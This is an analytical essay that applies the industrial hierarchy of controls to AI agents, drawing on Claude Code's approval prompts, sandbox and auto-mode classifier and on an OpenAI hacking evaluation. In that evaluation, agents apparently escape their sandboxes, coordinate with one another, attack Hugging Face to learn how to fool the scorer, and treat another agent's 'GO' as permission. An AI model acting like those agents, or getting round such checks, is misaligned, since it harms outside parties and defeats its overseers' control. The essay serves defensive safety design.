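# When withholding autonomy is the right safety control for AI agents

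## The hierarchy of controls, applied to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Suppose a firm wants an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database, correct addresses and delete inactive accounts. The firm can let the agent delete records so long as an employee approves each deletion, or it can give the agent no power to delete and have a person or another system do it instead.

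Requiring an employee's approval and withholding the power from the agent both look cautious, but approval works only when the employee reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse. Withholding the power works even when the employee would have missed the problem or approved the request anyway. The drawback is that dead accounts pile up or a person spends Friday afternoons on them. The general question is when to withhold a task or a power from an agent, and when to hand it over and rely on monitoring and guardrails (filters, classifiers and rules that should stop unsafe actions). Workplace safety has an established way of ordering such choices, the hierarchy of controls, and most of it applies to AI agents.

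### The five levels

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, lists five levels of control, best first. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example when a plant changes its process so that nobody handles a toxic chemical any more. Substitution swaps the hazard for something safer, as when a printer replaces solvent-based inks with plant-based ones. Engineering controls put something between the hazard and the worker, such as a barrier or ventilation. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter a dangerous area. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators, comes last.

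The higher controls differ from the lower ones mostly in how little they depend on people behaving well every time. The upper three levels work without much human action. The lower two need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors", according to CDC. A respirator, for example, protects only a worker who wears it. NIOSH's description of a good engineering control reflects the same idea. The control is part of the original design, users can't tamper with it, it needs little action from them, and it doesn't get in the way of the work. The last criterion matters because people find ways round a safeguard that slows them down.

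Elimination and substitution can be the hardest controls to add to an existing process, but the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. A firm that has not yet connected its agent to the database can withhold permission to delete records by leaving a box unticked. If the firm withdraws that permission two years later, after other departments have come to rely on the agent's clean-ups, those departments will have to rebuild their routines.

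### What supports the ranking

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg et al., 2022) reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised trials, covering 120 attempts to make workplaces safer. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Safety training alone was ineffective.

This is decent support for the main divide in the hierarchy, between controls that work by themselves and controls that work only when people cooperate, but not for all five ranks. Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so their results can't show that removing a hazard works better than fencing it off. That claim rests on logic (nobody can inhale a chemical that isn't in the building), which is good enough for most purposes. They also found limited evidence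 on administrative controls, rated only about a third of the studies as high quality, and had no way to check for publication bias. Their search ended in July 2015 and the studies all concern physical injuries to people, so applying the results to AI agents is an argument by analogy. The analogy is strongest where the mechanism is the same, that is, where safety depends on a person repeatedly doing the right thing.

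The number of levels in the hierarchy is a convention. North Carolina's Department of Labor, in *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?*, counts four because it merges elimination with substitution. The Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety, in *Hazard and Risk*, mentions a Canadian standard with an extra layer. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, calls the NIOSH pyramid "just one version of a flexible and expansive concept". So it should matter little whether a safeguard for an agent belongs on level two or level three.

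CCOHS tells employers to start at the top of the hierarchy, check whether each level is feasible before moving to the next, and use as many controls as the hazard requires. A firm that denies its agent permission to delete data should therefore still keep backups. The review also supports combining controls, since combined programmes had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls.

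### "What you don't have can't leak"

Chemical engineers developed a similar preference in response to disasters. In 1974 a cloud of leaked hydrocarbon exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz explained in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that the leak was so large because the plant converted only 6% of the hydrocarbon fed into it and had to recover and recycle the other 94%. His slogan was that what you don't have can't leak, and in a 1977 lecture, while an engineer at the British chemical company ICI, he argued that designers should first try to avoid having the dangerous material.

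Bhopal illustrates the slogan. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people there in 1984, was an intermediate at the pesticide plant, not a raw material or a product. Storing it was convenient but not essential, and the tank held about a hundred tons. Kletz wrote that if the plant had used up the gas as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

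Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. Hendershot lists its four strategies in AIChE's *Inherently Safer Design* (2012): substitute a less hazardous material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions, and simplify the plant. He contrasts it with three other kinds of protection. Passive measures reduce the risk without any device having to work, active ones rely on control systems and sprinklers, and procedural ones rely on rules and training.

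An agent's standing permissions are much like that tank. If the agent needs to delete records once a month but holds the delete right all year, then for most of the year the right is unused stock that is still available when something goes wrong. Minimising it could mean issuing a credential that expires after ten minutes and covers one table. Moderating it could mean that "delete" only hides a record for thirty days. Neither fully eliminates the hazard, but both are more effective than a warning in the agent's instructions.

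Kletz wrote of plants with large hazardous inventories, "I do not, of course, suggest that there should be any ban", and he expected that safer processes would often prove impossible. Sometimes the property that makes something hazardous also makes it useful. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which must be flammable to work as a fuel. Similarly, an agent that repairs servers must be able to change them. The choice for such work is either to give the agent that power, with good barriers around it, or to give up the work.

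A substitute that reduces one hazard will also affect others and may introduce new ones, so CDC wants employers to compare its risks with those of the original. For an agent, the usual substitute is a model that advises while a person acts. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study that maps the risks of workplace agents, found that the most frequent and most severe risks cluster at the point where people interpret and act on the agent's output. With an advice-only model, everything passes through that point. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes how this could go wrong. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the worker approves a fraud. The substitution can still be worthwhile, since the person can at least refuse to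 act on the advice.

Kletz warns that companies also applied the "don't have" idea to their staff. Before a gas plant at Longford, Australia, exploded in 1998, Esso had moved the plant's engineers to headquarters 200 miles away. The official report found that operators had lost expertise they used to pick up informally from the engineers, whose presence had been part of the plant's safety system. Anyone who withholds an agent from a task such as scanning logs for intruders should check that they aren't also removing a safeguard.

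### The levels translated

The table below carries the five levels over to the firm with the customer database.

| Level | For an AI agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The agent does not get the task or the power | The agent has no delete right and no other way to delete |
| Substitution | Something less autonomous does the task | A fixed script removes accounts that closed seven years ago |
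| Engineering control | A technical barrier surrounds an agent that has the power | The database refuses more than ten deletions an hour |
| Administrative control | People or instructions stand between the agent and the harm | An employee approves each deletion |
| Backups and rollback, in place of protective equipment | The harm occurs and the firm limits or reverses it | The firm restores last night's copy |

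Backups sit at the bottom, as gloves do, because they reduce the harm without removing the hazard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes prevention controls, which make failures rarer, from recovery controls, which limit their impact. Some actions can't be rolled back, though. A firm can restore a deleted record, but it can't recall leaked data and often can't recover a payment. For such actions, the bottom row of the table has few controls to offer, so firms have to rely on the rows above.

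The lower levels of the hierarchy are probably weaker for AI agents than in factories, where a worker who puts on gloves is protecting their own hands. An employee who approves an agent's request to delete data is protecting customers they will never meet, and will see so many harmless requests that clicking "yes" becomes a habit.

Some safeguards don't fit the table well. An automatic classifier that inspects each action and blocks the harmful ones is a technical barrier, so it belongs with the engineering controls. Unlike a machine guard, though, it works only with some probability. Suppose it stops 95% of harmful actions and the agent attempts twenty harmful deletions in a year. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a hundred attempts it is above 99%. Independence is a generous assumption when there is an attacker, because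 someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier will use it again. Attackers can reach an agent through prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads. A classifier is what Hendershot calls an active safeguard, one that has to function correctly each time, and it deserves less trust than a network block that leaves no connection.

Removing a permission has the opposite problem. It looks like elimination but may not be, because the hazard is gone only if no other route to the same result exists. An agent without a delete tool can still delete records if it has a command line and the database password. If it can edit records, it can overwrite every field with blanks, which has the same effect for the customer. Permissions can also pass between agents. Sotiropoulos describes a hypothetical coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for a firm's code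 repositories. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent with fewer rights, and an attacker's request then causes that agent to delete a private repository or make it public. Anyone reading the second agent's list of permissions would have thought this impossible. A firm that wants to claim elimination should therefore start from the result it fears and look for every route to it, including those through other agents and helpful colleagues.

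Hendershot thinks the label hardly matters in such borderline cases if the design is right. People disagree, for example, about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently or passively safe. The label matters a little more for agents, because a manager who hears "engineering control" may picture a physical barrier like a steel guard when the control is actually a classifier.

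### Autonomy, action space and capability

"Withholding autonomy" can mean requiring an agent to involve its user more or limiting the actions it can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows or shrinks with the agent's tools. The tool side of agency can be called the action space, meaning the set of actions an agent can take with its tools and permissions. Capability, or how well the agent performs on tests, is separate from both. In the paper's example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a great deal of autonomy and almost no power. Another agent might have dozens of tools but consult its user before using them.

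Their scale of autonomy has five levels, each named for the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any moment.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and may have no way to take over directly.
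4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

A capable agent can operate at any of these levels. The essay's main claim is that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and need not increase it each time the model improves.

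The firm that lets its agent delete with approval has chosen the fourth level. Feng and colleagues note that if a user can unlock a risky result with one simple approval, the agent's risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. They leave open how to keep approvers from approving actions without reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Moving to the first level, where the agent only assists, is a larger step and a different kind of control, because the person now does the work instead of only approving it. In the table's terms, that move replaces an administrative control with a substitution.

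Less autonomy is not always safer. Feng and colleagues allow that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that a person who intervened would add errors. A closely supervised agent that holds the administrator's password is more worrying than the calculator agent running unattended. For a harm like deletion, restricting what an agent can do is usually a stronger control than reducing its autonomy, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

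Limits on an agent's autonomy interact with limits on its tools. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, because a level of autonomy that was acceptable when the agent could only read data may be too risky once it can change data.

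### Least privilege and least agency

In computer security, the counterpart to eliminating a hazard is the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job needs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has extended the idea to systems built on language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the damage such systems do to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality is excessive when an agent that should only read documents has a plug-in that can also delete them. Permissions are excessive when an agent that should only look up data connects to the database under an account that can also insert, update and delete it. Autonomy is excessive when an application deletes a user's files without asking first.

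Most of OWASP's remedies rank high in the hierarchy. It advises developers to leave out tools the agent doesn't need and to avoid open-ended ones. An agent that has to write a file should get a tool that only writes files, because a command line would let it do nearly anything. OWASP also recommends that the database enforce limits on what the agent may do, instead of leaving this to the model's judgement, and that a human approve high-impact actions. Concern has grown as firms deploy more agents. The security company ReversingLabs reported that excessive agency rose from sixth place on OWASP's list in 2025 to third in 2026.

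In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list of risks for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list came with the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as granting agents "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Chris Hughes, who sat on the list's review board, notes in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP recommends least agency alongside least privilege against tool misuse, where an agent does harm while staying within its permissions. Sotiropoulos gives an example similar to the customer database, in which an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and it deletes them without failing any permission check.

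Least agency improves on least privilege because it limits how freely an agent acts as well as what it can access. But both principles allow whatever the task requires, so the limits depend on how the firm describes the task. An agent assigned to keep a database tidy needs permission to delete records, while one assigned to find records that someone might want to delete does not. Whoever writes the description therefore makes the safety decision, perhaps without noticing. Under the workplace hierarchy, the firm makes that decision explicitly, by first considering whether to give the agent the task at all.

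Developers don't seem to start there. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports the safeguards described by 35 people who build agent products. The most common, used by fourteen of them, was checking whether the agent had completed its tasks correctly, which leaves its tasks and powers unchanged. Nine controlled which data and tools the agent could reach, eight limited its tools or how it could use them, and five scaled back what they expected it to do. The sample is small, and many of these developers were trying to prevent wrong answers and wasted computing time more than disasters.

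## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it can read and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connect to the internet. Anthropic has tried most of the options open to the firm with the customer database. It first had a person approve each action, then tried a barrier around the agent, and then an automatic check. It has also published figures on how well each worked. Anthropic sells the product, so the figures deserve some suspicion, though several are unflattering.

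### Asking first

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can read commands and know which ones delete things.

Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and within weeks Anthropic saw that many had stopped paying attention. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

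A rate that high doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Other figures in the same announcement are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are capable of refusing, though many probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

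Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. Nearly every request is harmless, so a user who reads fifty in a row learns that reading them makes no difference. Reading also takes time and breaks concentration, while clicking "approve" is easy and only rarely does serious harm. The user gives each prompt less attention than the last, and eventually looks for a setting that turns the prompts off.

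Developers describe much the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% had become less careful over time, 20.6% approved by default, and fewer than half believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The true rates of carelessness are probably higher, since people were reporting their own.

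Even a user who reads the prompt may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

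Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. Still, the result gives no reason to expect training to fix the problem, and training was also the weakest remedy in the workplace studies.

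Approval prompts can fail because code runs before they appear. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user consented. In one case, a downloaded project could include a settings file whose commands ran at startup, before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder.

### Fewer questions inside a fence

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two restrictions. The agent can change files only in folders the user has opened to it, and it can connect only to approved servers, through a program that runs outside the sandbox. Each restriction depends on the other. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any passwords it could read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system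 to reach the network.

Within these limits, the agent works without asking for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts were also more worth reading, because they tended to mean that the agent was asking to go beyond the limits.

The sandbox gave the agent more autonomy by limiting the actions it could take. Anthropic could stop requiring approval for each file edit because an edit could no longer affect the rest of the computer. In the hierarchy of controls, the sandbox is an engineering control, but it comes close to elimination for actions outside its boundary, because the agent can't take them even if the user approves.

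Anthropic took the same reasoning further in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Most Cowork users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic decided not to depend on their judgement. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folder the user has selected, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Cowork can open the folder as read-only, with read and write access, or with read and write access but no deletion. The last option is like leaving the delete box unticked for the customer database, and it works equally well whether or not the user is attentive.

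Sandboxing has drawbacks too. Each new thing the agent needs to do requires configuration, and some work needs network or system access that the sandbox blocks. Isolation also prevented corporate security teams' monitoring software from detecting activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now offers these teams logs to read afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

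### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from millions of interactions to examine how much autonomy people give agents. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before Claude stops), compared with 5% for new users.

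Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy more than a loss of vigilance, with users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems partly right, but users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much. Catching a dangerous command was not a common reason. Interruption also suits mistakes that unfold slowly, such as a rewrite of the wrong part of a program. If a single command deletes a database, watching the screen only lets the user find out sooner.

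How much this matters depends on how often agents do things that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The data came from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, not from Claude Code. A Claude model classified the actions, and it couldn't always tell a real action from a test.

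If roughly one action in 125 is irreversible, a firm can often withhold those few powers from an agent and leave it nearly everything else. This fails when the irreversible action is the agent's whole job. An agent meant to email customers can still write drafts, but it is not much use if it can't send them.

### Auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second AI model approves actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without this check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second model, a classifier.

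The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, errs towards blocking, and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second is slower and rechecks only what the first flagged, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not its explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation can't affect the result. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

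The second stage cut false alarms, but it also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% when Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

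Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic also warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Five months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions on all plans. The main evidence for the switch was an experiment on how well people do the job the classifier was taking over.

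### The test with 1,053 developers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

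Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining numbers come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters to anyone who plans to use both controls. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. If human and automatic misses were independent, the testers would have caught about sixteen, so people seem to tend to miss the same commands that auto mode does. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds very little as a second check.

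Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is some of the better evidence that fatigue makes approval prompts less effective. Low stakes alone don't explain the decline, because the testers had nothing to lose at any point in the session.

Low stakes may well explain part of the 13.6%, though. Someone whose own database was at risk would presumably look harder. Anthropic also didn't report a comparison group of careful reviewers told to look for danger, so we can't tell from the study how auto mode compares with human review at its best. The planted commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch, because a command that is clearly dangerous and has little to do with the task stands out more than an agent's overenthusiastic attempt to help,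 which looks like ordinary problem-solving. Until Anthropic publishes a larger set of real cases, the 17% miss rate from March is probably a better guide to how often the classifier misses that second kind of error.

People do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's testers were judging destructive commands and Yan's participants were judging actions such as buying an unrequested airport lounge pass. But the study's design may also have helped. Participants saw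 18 prompts instead of dozens, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Human approval seems to work best when requests are few and readable and a good share of them are bad, whereas coding agents tend to produce many requests that are hard to read and rarely bad.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the stakes were real, this evidence avoids one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the gap could partly reflect differences in the work rather than the control. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.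 The experiment and the session data have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so auto mode is fairly likely to be safer than manual approval as most people practise it.

### When a check is good enough

The firm with the customer database should therefore assume that the employee who reviews each deletion will approve nearly all of them. If the firm would refuse to let the agent delete records unsupervised, requiring approval for each deletion shouldn't change that decision much.

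Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live software and data that a business depends on. This seems at odds with the 13.6%. The recommendation makes more sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer expects trouble each time. The firm could come closer to those conditions by having the agent propose one monthly list of deletions, as Claude Code does with a plan, instead of asking four hundred times.

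Yan's experiment also tested something closer to withholding autonomy. One group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, and the group as a whole blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who had no rules and judged every action. The "never" rules stopped every action they covered. An "ask" rule is less cautious than it feels, because it postpones the decision until the agent has a specific, reasonable-sounding request and the user wants to get on with the day.

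An automatic check can also justify giving an agent more autonomy. Suppose a coding agent works in one project folder, with every earlier version saved and no passwords within reach. It could hardly test its own code without shell commands, so withholding them would remove most of its value. If auto mode misses a bad command, the developer loses an afternoon of work. That loss is tolerable, so forbidding shell commands would be too cautious. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. This may be because constant supervision slows developers down, although keener users may have switched to auto mode first.

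The same miss rate is unacceptable where one failure would be a disaster, and in some cases the check offers almost no protection. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a prompt. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the instruction, a classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action had no grounds to block it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented the leak.

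The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about AI security, has made this point since auto mode appeared. In March he objected that a protection built on an AI model is non-deterministic, so an attack that fails once may succeed on another try. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also noticed that auto mode's default settings let the agent install any package that a project already lists, so they would not protect against a listed package that an attacker had tampered with.

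The August figures only partly persuaded Willison. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it would have let through. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents. Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts in an outside test had succeeded against auto mode, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He preferred to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in about 80% of attempts, and Willison agreed with him that only a sandbox is safe where an attacker might take an interest.

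Anthropic's engineers don't really dispute this. They describe auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and advise developers to design the containment first. The disagreement is mostly about the defaults. Anthropic made auto mode the default and left the sandbox for users to switch on. Willison would have the sandbox on from the start and let users loosen its restrictions when the work requires it. The choice may not matter much for a hobby project, but Willison's default is better on a computer that also holds the keys to a company's servers, because a user who never opens the settings is also unlikely to read the prompts.

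## Isolation in OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026

Willison's advice to run agents in a sandbox depends on the sandbox holding. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Without any person telling them to, the agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been relying on a technical barrier, the kind of control that did best in the workplace studies, rather than on tired employees to refuse requests.

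### The test and its one open door

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models could do if misused and what safeguards they need before release. To measure the most the models could do, it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work. That made sense for measurement, but it left the sandbox to provide most of the protection.

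In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment". The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package store on its own network. All the agents shared this store, which could reach the internet. OpenAI later said in its technical report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as the company then understood it.

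NIOSH calls for engineering controls that users can't tamper with. A steel machine guard usually meets that standard, partly because the worker isn't spending days looking for a gap in it. OpenAI's barrier, however, enclosed agents whose task was to find gaps.

### About 1,200 agents on a message board

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

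Most of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and had never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR considers this a stronger motive than stealing answers, the motive OpenAI had emphasised in July. The agents didn't need to fool the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

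Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined anyway. Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

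METR's counts are approximate because the investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, and the questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The broad story is still well supported, because OpenAI's account matches it on most points.

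### The events of 19 July

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's tests kept running. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. They accessed credentials for other internal systems and made changes that may have exposed part of the company's infrastructure to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the next day its staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected.

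OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. In late May an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity took the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day.

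The barrier failed, and the people who could have stopped the test at that point also failed. The on-call staff had a real warning and had to decide whether it justified interrupting other people's work. That task differs from approving dozens of routine prompts a day, but it is also hard to get right.

### What the stronger controls would have cost

OpenAI could have removed the hazard by not running the test. It would then have had to guess how well its models hack, and might have put weak safeguards on a dangerous model or heavy restrictions on a harmless one. In August, for example, OpenAI tightened security around its next model, Astra, after finding preliminary evidence that it might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. This reason for testing is weaker for the experimental model, which no customer was going to use, but a company also needs to know how dangerous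 the models on its own computers are.

Cancelling ExploitGym wouldn't have eliminated the hazard, because agents first left each other messages, and first reached the internet without permission, during training runs in May. OpenAI would also have had to keep its agents away from shared services during training.

An easier form of elimination would have been to drop the tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found this overlap afterwards, but it could have identified the unsolved tasks beforehand. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, so dropping them could have hidden a new level of skill in the first model able to solve one. OpenAI could have kept them for a separate run under tighter isolation.

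Running fewer agents would be what chemical engineers call minimising the inventory. One attempt at each task takes 898 agents per model. If results on different tasks are roughly independent, that is enough to estimate the model's overall success rate to within about three percentage points. But fewer attempts would miss more of the rare successes. If a model can solve a certain task one time in twenty, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time, while twenty attempts will all fail only 36% of the time. Attackers can try as often as they like, so OpenAI has good reason to care about rare successes.

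Running fewer agents would have helped mainly by giving each one fewer others to work with. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. But 898 agents could still have formed a group, since it took only one to start the main board and more than fifty joined within hours. Small batches, each with its own package store, would have been safer, and would have slowed the evaluation more than they reduced what OpenAI learned. OpenAI could also have limited how long each agent reasoned, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, but it would then have learned less about what a patient attacker with a large budget could get out of the model.

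The best option was probably to run the test on machines with no outside connection. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman, a compliance director at ProCircular, argued that OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from the public internet. The agents' targets ran on machines that OpenAI provided, so the tasks didn't require the internet, and OpenAI could have loaded the software packages in advance. An agent would occasionally have failed because it lacked a tool, making its score too low, but testers could have found many of these cases in the logs and rerun them.

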